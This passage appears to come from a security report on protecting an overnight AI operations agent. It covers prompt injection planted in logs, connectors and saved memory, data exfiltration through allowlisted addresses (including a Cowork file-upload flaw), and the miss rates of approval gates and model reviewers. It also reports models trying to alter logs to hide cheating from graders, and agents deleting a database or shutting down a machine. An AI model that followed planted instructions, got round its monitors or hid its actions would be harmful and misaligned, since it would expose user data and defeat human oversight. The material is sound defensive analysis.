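The broker does let the shop intervene. An attacker who can't steal the token has to work through the agent, one request at a time, and loses access when the shop closes the session. The shop can also add rules, such as allowing a rollback of checkout only while its error rate is high, which would prevent the rollback of a healthy release. But if checkout is failing and the previous release would corrupt new orders, the broker will still add the release token, because the request meets every rule.

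## What the agent reads and where it can send data

Error messages in the shop's logs often include text that shoppers typed, such as an address that checkout couldn't handle. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other log text that outsiders choose, such as the URLs they request and the usernames they try at a login page. An attacker can get text into the log without special access, because the log is meant to record what outsiders do.

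Planted text can usually do serious harm only if the agent also has access to something valuable and can send data out or change a live system. For example, the agent might make a web request that sends customers' addresses to a stranger. An agent that constantly reads strangers' text can be fairly safe if it can't send data or commands anywhere. Open internet access can also be fairly safe if the agent holds nothing worth taking. A company therefore has to set its rules for incoming text and outgoing traffic together.

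### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and an agent with all three may collect the private data and send it out. Besides sending messages, an agent can pass on data inside a web address, either by loading an image from that address or by offering its user a link to click.

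Willison's rule allows an agent any two of three abilities, but not all three: reading private data, reading text from untrusted sources, and sending data out. This rules out a lot of useful software. An email assistant, for example, reads a private inbox, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and sends replies. Willison also describes a GitHub connector that had all three abilities by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

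Willison lists more than a dozen products that have had flaws of this kind, including ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can't do that for a customer who combines its tool with other companies' tools, and connectors make such combinations easy.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If a planted log line leads the shop's agent to roll back a healthy release, customers can't check out, but nobody has stolen anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

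- It can process untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant, and the shop has the same choices:

| What the agent gives up | Meta's email assistant | The shop's agent |
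|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads messages only from trusted senders | Reads logs without anything shoppers typed, and misses faults that an odd address caused |
| Sensitive systems and data | Works in a test environment without the real inbox | Works on a copy of the shop, and can't repair the real one |
| Changing things or communicating externally | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Diagnoses the fault and leaves the repair to an engineer |

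Amazon chose something close to the last row for AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in live cloud systems. According to AWS, the agent's built-in tools can open tickets and support cases but can't change anything else. A planted instruction can't make those tools restart checkout, but they also can't restart it overnight to save an engineer from getting up.

Because Meta's rule applies to a session, an agent can sometimes give up one property and gain another partway through. Meta describes an agent that starts on the open internet with no access to anything sensitive, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is safer than having all the properties at once, but if the agent later needs another web page, it can't fetch it.

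Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers unwanted changes as well as data theft. Posting as simonw, he soon objected that Meta's diagram wrongly marked untrusted input plus the power to change things as safe whenever the agent has no sensitive access. For example, an agent that can only update the shop's public status page holds no secrets, but a planted line could still make it announce that the shop has closed. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

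ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same reasoning in a commercial product. It disables tools an attacker could use to get data out and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The setting began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, and Willison (2026) thought it looked very good. It doesn't stop injections, because a planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still influence the answer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out. OpenAI also warns that data may still get out through apps the user has left on. Using the mode means losing useful features, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

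The shop's agent has all three of Meta's properties and works at night, when nobody is awake to supervise it. Fully removing any of the three would end the night-time repairs, so the shop has to limit each one as far as the job allows.

### How a trusted connector delivers untrusted text

A connector whose code is safe can still bring in an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check, then loads a project's README, or introductory page, in which a stranger has planted instructions. Anything a company connects to an agent may contain malicious code or deliver malicious text. The company can reduce the risk from the code by reading it, verifying who signed it and using a fixed version, but these steps don't protect against malicious text, which may be different every time the agent requests it.

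Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes this flaw in an assistant that Google offers to its cloud customers. An outsider could send a web request containing instructions, and the customer's system would log it. When the customer asked the assistant about the logs, the assistant could follow the instructions and present a convincing link to a fraudulent site. The customer wouldn't see the planted text without opening the full details of the log entry.

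By March 2025, Google had fixed the problem by having the assistant stop turning web addresses into clickable links when it summarises logs. Like the repairs on Willison's list, this fix makes planted text less useful to an attacker but doesn't keep it out of the prompt.

Filters have particular trouble detecting malicious instructions in logs. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, hid 32 such instructions in realistic cloud logs and tested commercial filters on them. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same instructions outside a log. Amazon's didn't inspect the results of tool calls. Shah attributes the misses to the surrounding timestamps and service names, which make an instruction look like part of a normal repair procedure. Logs also contain a lot of legitimate repair advice, which an agent that repairs systems has good reason to read.

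Some models will act on that advice even without an attacker. Shah also gave the models harmless logs, some of which recorded completed repairs. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, responded with a dangerous command in 44% of those trials. The shop's logs could easily contain a note about last month's rollback, and an agent that treats the note as an order would repeat the rollback.

An agent that cannot change anything can still do damage if its user believes what it writes. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a misleading summary may delay the response to a real break-in. They recommend showing which parts of a log came from outsiders and requiring the model to cite the entries that support any claim that an event was harmless. The shop's engineers depend on such a summary every morning, so they would need at least a link from each claim to the original log entry, created by ordinary software,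 not the model.

AWS says prompt injection could reach its own agent through logs and resource tags, and makes customers responsible for connecting only sources with trusted data. That is reasonable for an internal database, but a public shop can't meet the condition because its logs, by design, include text from shoppers it can't vet. Restricting which employees can write to the logs doesn't change this.

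Anthropic still thinks companies should screen tool results as thoroughly as web pages. A small, fast model can screen the text before it reaches the main model. This adds a delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to checking afterwards, when a theft by an authorised agent looks like any other successful request.

### Tools that can change after approval

A company that approves a connector is approving what it does that day. Whether the approval stays meaningful depends largely on where the connector runs:

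| | Local tool | Remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the version | The company, which can fix it at one version | The operator, who can change it at any time |
| What the company can inspect | The code | Mostly the tool's behaviour |
| Security fixes | Arrive only when the company updates the tool | Arrive without any action by the company |
| What a malicious tool can reach | Whatever its machine and permissions allow | Whatever the agent sends it and whatever accounts it can use |

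Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises treating any others as untrusted. It suggests first testing a new tool on fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. This would expose a tool that is malicious from the start, but not one that becomes malicious a month later.

Fixing a local tool at one version is also only a partial safeguard, because any pages it fetches from an online service can still change. Local tools may also run outside the agent's sandbox, as they do in Cowork's local version, because some have to interact with other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic treats local tools like any other software a user might install and lets companies decide which ones to allow.

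Suppose the shop uses a remote connector to its log store, and the connector's operator adds a function that shares a log as a public web page. The agent now has a new way to send data out, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything. The shop can guard against this by permitting only the functions its engineers have reviewed. AWS similarly advises customers who add their own MCP servers to allow only read-only actions, check that the people who use the connected services are trustworthy, and regularly audit which servers are connected.

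### Memory that outlives the session

Planted text can also affect later sessions, because agents increasingly save notes, instruction files and unfinished work. An instruction that gets into any of these comes back every time the agent starts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites, which bypassed its permission checks.

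Memory therefore creates a gap in any rule that applies to one session, including Meta's. An agent could read a stranger's text on Monday with no access to anything sensitive, save a note, and open the note on Tuesday with access to the live database. Each session would appear to follow the rule. To close the gap, a company has to treat the note as untrusted input on Tuesday.

That is difficult if the agent's software has not kept a record of where the note came from. Shah and Kathrotia discuss a failure called authority collapse, in which the software merges or rewrites memories and keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on it. For example, if a shopper writes that the engineers have approved a rollback, the software could store the approval without recording that the claim came from a shopper. In the study they cite, authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of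 memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

The labels have their own weaknesses. A model often has to assign them, and it may be reading the attacker's text as it does so. It is safer for ordinary software to record the source when a tool returns its result, because a false claim of origin in the text then has no effect. Labels also spread. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one shopper's log line makes the whole night's summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

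Software also shortens the prompt during a long session by summarizing older parts. In one cited set of tests, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. An engineer's instruction never to roll back past Monday's database change could disappear this way before the agent reads the stranger's line. Extracting such instructions before summarizing and keeping them word for word preserved most of them. The shop would do better to put that limit in its release system, where summarizing can't remove it.

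Anthropic expects companies to need classifiers that screen saved material whenever a session starts. The shop could more simply start the agent fresh every night with a page of notes that only engineers can edit. The agent then won't remember that Tuesday's restart made things worse unless an engineer writes it down. This loss may matter less than it seems, because memory can mislead an agent even without an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, after the facts changed, agents that only added to their memories did worse than agents with no memory.

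### Reports from other agents

A company can have a second agent, often called a sub-agent, read untrusted text and report to the main agent, which can act but never receives the original text. AWS recommends this separation for coding agents and advises giving the sub-agent read-only access.

The buffer works only if little can pass through it. If the sub-agent writes its report in free text, a planted instruction can get the sub-agent to repeat it. Anthropic warns that the main agent may then trust the report more than it would have trusted the web page, because the report came from inside the company. A report limited to structured facts, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, leaves much less room for this, but it also leaves out anything the designers of the list didn't expect.

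The same caution applies to other teams' agents. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, the agent has been able to collaborate with such agents since the company's Ignite conference in 2026, and an event in a connected service can start its work. Even if the colleagues who run those other agents are trustworthy, a report from one of the agents can contain text written by a stranger.

### Closing the ways out

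Egress controls usually block every outgoing connection except those to an allowlist of approved destinations. NVIDIA advises limiting the list to what the agent's tasks need and enforcing it at every network boundary with controls that the agent can't reach. When NVIDIA's testers faced rules like these, they couldn't connect directly to the agent's machine and had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. Secrets could still leak through the chat.

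Allowlists differ in how much of a request they check. The simplest firewalls check only the destination's IP address. Microsoft notes that services such as GitHub use large and frequently changing ranges of addresses, so a list of addresses soon goes out of date and breaks the agent. A filter that checks domain names avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish between reading a page on a permitted site and uploading a file to it.

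An inspecting proxy can make that distinction. It decrypts each request, examines it, then encrypts it again and sends it on. The company can then allow downloads from a site but not uploads, or allow requests only for its own account. But it has to write and maintain rules for every service. Like a credential broker, the proxy is also worth attacking, because it decrypts all the traffic.

Strict rules interfere with legitimate work too. An agent investigating why checkout is failing may need a page from the payment company's website that nobody thought to permit. If the company running the agent permits every site it might need, the list of permitted sites no longer protects much. The list's protection also depends on what the permitted services can do themselves. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but they were allowed to call a package service that did.

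### Data that left through an approved address

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in Claude Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only addresses on an allowlist, and one of them was Anthropic's service for developers, which Cowork needs to call the model.

An outside party reported that an attacker could steal files by having Claude send them to an allowed destination. A malicious file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The sandbox worked as designed, and its proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

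All three parts of Willison's trifecta were present. The private files and the untrusted file were in the same folder, and the agent could send data to an address that nobody had reason to suspect. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but permitting its own service also permitted uploads to any customer's account. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits every function available there.

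Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that inspects requests and accepts only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also prevents the agent from having Anthropic's servers fetch something for it. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because the company's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

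Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that gained administrator rights there, as in the July escape, might be able to disable it. The repair fixes the reported flaw, but it probably depends more on the virtual machine's security than a proxy outside the machine would.

Any service that many customers share could have the same problem. If the shop permits its cloud provider's storage service by name, the agent may be able to write to another customer's storage. The shop has to find out whether its proxy can restrict requests to the shop's own account, and which functions it can turn off.

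### Azure SRE Agent's network settings

Microsoft's operations agent offers three network modes. Microsoft's *Network Controls* page recommends each for a different kind of work:

| Mode | Where the agent can send traffic | What Microsoft recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Anywhere on the internet | Short-term development or testing with no access to sensitive data |
| Limited | Only to hosts on an allowlist | Restricting destinations without a private network |
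| Azure VNet | Mostly through the customer's own virtual network (VNet), under its firewall rules | Sensitive or regulated data, and live systems that need network-level control |

The default network mode is Unrestricted. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the agent is fully functional in this mode and can take management actions over the public internet. A customer who connects the agent to live systems and keeps the default is therefore using the mode Microsoft recommends for tests. Limited mode is the simplest way to get deny-by-default networking, since Microsoft's *Configure Network Controls* describes it as denying everything except listed hosts.

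Microsoft (2026) announced on 25 August that the VNet option was generally available. An older page, written during the preview, summed up this mode as sending all outbound traffic through the customer's network, though it listed connectors as an exception further down. The current documentation sets out more exceptions:

| Traffic in Azure VNet mode | Route | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
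| The customer's log stores, databases and on-site systems | The customer's network | Yes, with its own routes and firewall rules |
| The service that runs the agent, calls to the model, and Microsoft's monitoring data | Microsoft's managed network | No |
| Connectors | The public internet | No |
| Remote MCP servers, software package registries and code repositories | The customer's network, or Microsoft's if an administrator turns on a bypass | Yes |
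| Any extra hosts an administrator lists for the bypass | Microsoft's managed network | Yes |

Microsoft counts connectors and remote MCP servers separately here. The bypasses exist partly because many firewalls check only numeric addresses and can't track the changing addresses of services such as GitHub. Microsoft calls the bypasses a transitional measure, and a customer can set a policy that stops anyone from turning them on.

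The customer has no such option for connectors. If the shop used this agent with a connector to its ticket system, a ticket containing customers' addresses would travel outside the shop's network, and the shop's firewall could not block or record it. The shop would have to limit what the connector's account can do and look for evidence in the ticket system's records. Microsoft provides an audit view of allowed and refused requests, but warns that it covers only decisions under the agent's egress policy and leaves out some connector and platform activity.

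If the network blocks a request, the agent reports the failure and continues with whatever it can still reach. This is sensible, but an agent that can't read the payment logs, for example, may identify the wrong cause of a problem. An agent that can also make repairs should probably stop when a request is blocked and alert someone.

### One log line at the shop

Suppose a stranger fills in the shop's address form with text that looks like an engineer's recommendation to roll back checkout and send recent customer records to an outside address for analysis. Checkout can't process the text as an address, so it logs an error that includes it, and the agent reads the error that night.

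The shop can make the theft difficult. AWS advises customers to remove personal data before it enters the logs, because its agent doesn't filter it out of summaries. This leaves much less to steal, although some personal data will be missed and engineers will lose details they sometimes need. The shop can also limit outgoing traffic to the log store, the cloud platform, the release system, the model's provider and the place where the agent leaves its morning summary. The outside address isn't on that list, so a request to it fails. The summary should be plain text without links or images, because the stranger could try to use them to get data out when an engineer opens it.

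None of this prevents the rollback, which uses only permitted addresses, and the credential broker would add the release token as usual. To protect the release system, the shop has to deal with the incoming text, most practically by splitting the agent in two. One part reads the logs and holds only the log token. It fills in a form with the name of the failing service, the time the errors began and a type of fault from a fixed list. The other part receives the form and can request a restart or a rollback, but it never reads the log.

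The stranger's note doesn't fit on the form, but neither does an unusual fault, which the second part would have to leave for the morning. The note could still lead the first part to choose the wrong type of fault or report a failure that never happened. The shop can prevent an invented failure by having ordinary software count the errors. But a stranger can also push up the real count by sending thousands of broken orders, with no planted instruction in any of them. The form would then be accurate, but rolling back checkout would still be a mistake.

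## Approving or blocking individual actions

An approval gate could stop that mistaken rollback. The gate can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, and each works from different information and makes different mistakes.

| Gate | What it has to go on | What it decides | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | What the prompt shows, often one line of code, plus their own knowledge of the business | Whether the action seems wise | Gets tired, misreads the command or trusts the agent too much |
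| A fixed rule | Details of the request, such as the action, the target and the time | Whether the request matches a pattern | Allows harm that its author didn't foresee, and blocks harmless requests that happen to match |
| A second model | The request and part of the agent's history | Whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it | Misjudges some cases, and tends to misjudge similar ones in the same way |

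In the shop's case, a rule that allows a rollback whenever checkout's error rate is high would allow this one, because the stranger's broken orders did raise the rate. A second model might detect that the failed orders all look alike, if it can read the logs. An engineer would probably ask why a release that had worked all week suddenly stopped working. But the shop's engineer is asleep, and human reviewers approve nearly every request anyway.

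### How carefully people approve

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. A sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% but didn't make users more selective about the rest. By August 2026, they were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 97. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, a rate that boredom can't explain. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

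Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so people guarding their own database might do better. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, and is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

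Besides tiring users, many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

People are better at blocking excessive actions when the prompt describes the consequence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The session was short, and some participants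 may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 13.6%.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises Anthropic's usage data, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This suits work that someone can undo, but people may not step in quickly enough to prevent damage that they can't. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

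### Rules written to avoid the prompts

A good fixed rule is the most dependable of the three gates because it isn't subject to fatigue. The shop's limit of three restarts per alert applies regardless of what the model has read. But users write many of their rules to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands through, and that many of these rules allow anything run with a programming language such as Python. An agent can do almost anything with a Python script, so a rule like this practically removes the gate. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

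Rules set in advance can also postpone decisions instead of settling them. Yan asked a second group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were then asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, a smaller share than people who had no rules did.

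### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that takes over most approval decisions. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the second model, which makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with written reasoning. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software passes the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

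The main target is overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it found. The full process missed about 17% of such actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. By using the full process, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

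The shop might choose the quick check instead. If its agent makes two changes a night and the same rates apply, the quick check would wrongly stop it about once every six nights, and the full process about once every four months. The shop may accept a needless phone call every six nights because the quick check misses fewer dangerous actions.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex feature of that name examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and other actions that would normally need a person's approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. The sandbox handles 9,280 and the reviewer gets the other 720. The reviewer refuses seven, and the agent finds a safer way in four of those cases, so a person has to deal with only three requests instead of 720.

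The two companies also give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. OpenAI's reviewer gets tool results and can run its own read-only checks, which gives it more evidence but also exposes it to planted text.

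Neither arrangement quite suits the shop. Anthropic's reviewer decides what is authorised from the user's messages. At three in the morning, the only one is a standing instruction to keep checkout running, which could seem to authorise almost any rollback. OpenAI's reviewer could check the proposed rollback against the logs, but it would then also read the stranger's text.

### What the error rates depend on

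The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches varies enormously with the test:

| Reviewer | What it had to judge | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's own staff | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, April 2026 | Operations tasks with deliberately vague limits | 19% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
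| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Invented cases of overeager behaviour | 90.3% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Invented prompt injections of three serious kinds | 99.3% |

The 19% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. The test's requests made the goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk open, as a hurried engineer's request might. More than a third of the agents' changes never reached the reviewer because the agents made them by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. Of the actions it examined, the reviewer allowed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The test was meant to be hard and the product has changed since, but operations agents do get vague requests about live systems.

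Prompt injection results look much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks against each of several models, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The reviewer made a large difference in the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

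In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the reviewer is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of it could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run an innocent-looking package that steals data.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested almost this situation by hiding harmful behaviour inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, so the command itself looked fine. Without any approval, 71.6% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. A fixed-rule checker did no better than auto mode because it also judged mainly the text of the command.

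The proposed remedy is to run the command first in a disposable copy of the workspace, with the network off, and give the reviewer a report of what changed. This cut the harm to 6.9% when used inside Claude Code. It works because the software can throw the copy away. A payment or a restart of live checkout takes effect outside the copy, so the shop can't test either this way. The shop could try a rollback on a test copy of its whole system, but that copy would need realistic orders and an up-to-date database to reveal the problem.

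### Ten actions and a 17% miss rate

Even if a reviewer misses only 17% of overeager actions, at least one is likely to get through when agents attempt many. Suppose a company's agents attempt ten in a month, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. With the newer 11% miss rate, it is still 69%.

The 17% is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, about nine of which got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, so the chance of at least one miss in ten cases could be between 61% and 97%.

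The ten chances may not be independent either. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. If the reviewer takes a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, it will probably make the same mistake about the next such action. In the extreme case, all ten actions pass or fail together, so the chance of any getting through falls to 17%, which is also the chance of all ten getting through.

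Retries can make blocking less effective. An agent that has been refused may try another route to the same goal, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version is approved. The limit of three refusals in a row exists partly for this reason.

Having a person check the commands that the model reviewer allows also helps less than it seems. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode would have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the model's, they should have refused about 16 of those, but they refused only six. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

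### When a person still has to decide

Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still "operating the system one click at a time", so the agent has not removed the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

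People could approve a whole plan instead of each step. They seem to take plans more seriously, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them, though many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety. Microsoft objects that everything after the approval runs unchecked. A plan to "restore checkout" that was sensible when approved at 3:04 can be wrong by 3:10.

Even so, Microsoft keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The tester study slightly weakens the case for this advice, because even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. Interrupting a person is worthwhile only if such requests are rare and the prompt shows what will change, what could go wrong and what evidence supports the action. The reviewer can then use information the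 software lacks, such as the fact that a big sale starts at nine.

Azure SRE Agent currently uses a simple version of this. It can read freely, but changes need a person's approval and deletions are blocked. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, and is still developing a separate guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard would allow a restart of a spare test machine but hold the same restart on a critical server. It would also hold any action whose supporting checks had failed. The guard also has to cover every route to an action. When Microsoft's agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine, it used a path that the approval policy didn't intercept.

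### Sorting actions by what they could cost

Most actions can be sorted by whether the company can undo the harm and how bad it could get before then. A command can be easy to reverse even when its effects aren't. Restarting a checkout service brings it back, for example, but customers who gave up may not return. Anthropic used similar criteria to grade incidents. An overwritten scratch file that the user can restore scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

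If the harm is small and easy to undo, the action can be logged and run without approval. If the action is easy to undo but does serious harm in the meantime, a fixed rule should limit when and how often it runs, and a second model can check for anything unusual. If the company can't undo the action and the harm is serious, a person should decide. A company can also move an action from one group to another. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions lets customers cancel mistaken deletions that would previously have been permanent.

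Two people should approve an action when one bad approval could cause a loss the company might not survive, or could disable the other gates. The second person protects against a dishonest or deceived colleague as well as a tired one. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the Kiro incident. But two people who read the same recommendation from the agent may make the same mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports that 50 professional analysts chose the option their agent had been randomly assigned to favour 86% of the time. The analysts were making judgement calls in statistics, not approving dangerous commands, but it would be sensible for the second approver to look at the evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation or the first approver's answer.

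The shop could sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo the harm? | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Yes, as long as the data stays inside | None, given the limits on where the agent can send data |
| Restart checkout during an alert | Mostly, though it may lose a few minutes of orders | Fixed rule: no more than three restarts per alert |
| Restart checkout a fourth time, or with no alert open | Mostly, but repeated restarts keep the shop closed | One engineer |
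| Roll back to the previous release, with no database change since | Usually, by releasing the newer version again | Fixed rule, then a second model |
| Roll back past a database change, or to a release with a known security hole | Perhaps not, because orders may be corrupted or data stolen | One engineer, with the change or the hole named in the request |
| Delete a service, the order database or a backup | Perhaps not at all | Outside the agent's permissions, and two engineers if a person wants to do it |
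| Widen the agent's permissions or loosen these gates | The setting, yes, but not what the agent does in the meantime | Outside the agent's permissions, and two engineers |

The two kinds of rollback use the same command and token. The release system can distinguish them without a model if it records which releases changed the database and which have known vulnerabilities. This check would block the rollback that corrupts new orders, which the narrow permissions and the credential broker both allowed.

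It wouldn't stop the rollback that the stranger caused with thousands of broken orders, if the previous release is sound. The second model may or may not block that rollback, but the shop can undo it in the morning, so an imperfect check is acceptable here.

When an action needs an engineer's approval, the agent has to phone someone and wait. If nobody answers, the request should count as refused, even though checkout stays down. The shop will sometimes lose a night's orders this way, and should decide beforehand that it prefers that loss to an unsupervised rollback that might corrupt its order database.

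## Watching, stopping and recovering

Some harmful actions will get past every gate, perhaps because the release system's list of database changes has a mistake, or because a tired engineer approves one. The shop then has to notice the harm, stop the agent and repair the damage. A good record of what the agent did makes all of this much easier.

### What a useful record contains

The shop's cloud platform already writes a line in its audit log for every restart, with the account, the action, the service and the time. An investigator can learn from it that night-operations restarted checkout at 3:04, but not why. A fuller record of the same call might look like this:

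| Field | Entry for the restart at 3:04 | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | night-operations, session 4417 | Which agent to stop |
| Person it acted for | Nobody, because an alert started the session | Whether anyone asked for this |
| Tool call | Restart checkout | What the agent tried to do, even if the attempt failed |
| Permission used | Restart token, scoped to checkout | Which credential to revoke, and whether it allowed too much |
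| Approval | Fixed rule, first of three permitted restarts | Which gate let the action through |
| Result | Checkout restarted | Whether the action took effect |
| Text the agent had read | 212 log lines, nine of them containing text from shoppers | Where a planted instruction could have come from |

Azure SRE Agent records much of this automatically. According to Microsoft's *Audit agent actions*, its log holds the name, input and output of every tool call, along with each decision to approve or reject a proposed action. Every entry carries the agent's identity and a trace ID shared by all entries for the same request, so an investigator can follow the request from the user's message through the tool calls to the reply.

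Microsoft's *Observability for AI systems* recommends recording who made a request and which permissions applied, because these details help investigators tell a model's mistake from an attack. But the fields Microsoft lists as common to all entries in the agent's log don't include either detail. A customer may therefore have to match the agent's log against the cloud platform's to find them.

The agent must not be able to edit the record. When OpenAI investigated the models behind the Hugging Face breach, it found that they had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The shop can get similar protection by having the credential broker and the cloud platform write the records, and by sending copies to an account that night-operations can't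 reach.

### Why a harmful call can look like ordinary work

In an example from Microsoft, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them to the email agent, which forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No program crashes and no request fails, so the usual health measures, such as speed and error rate, stay normal.

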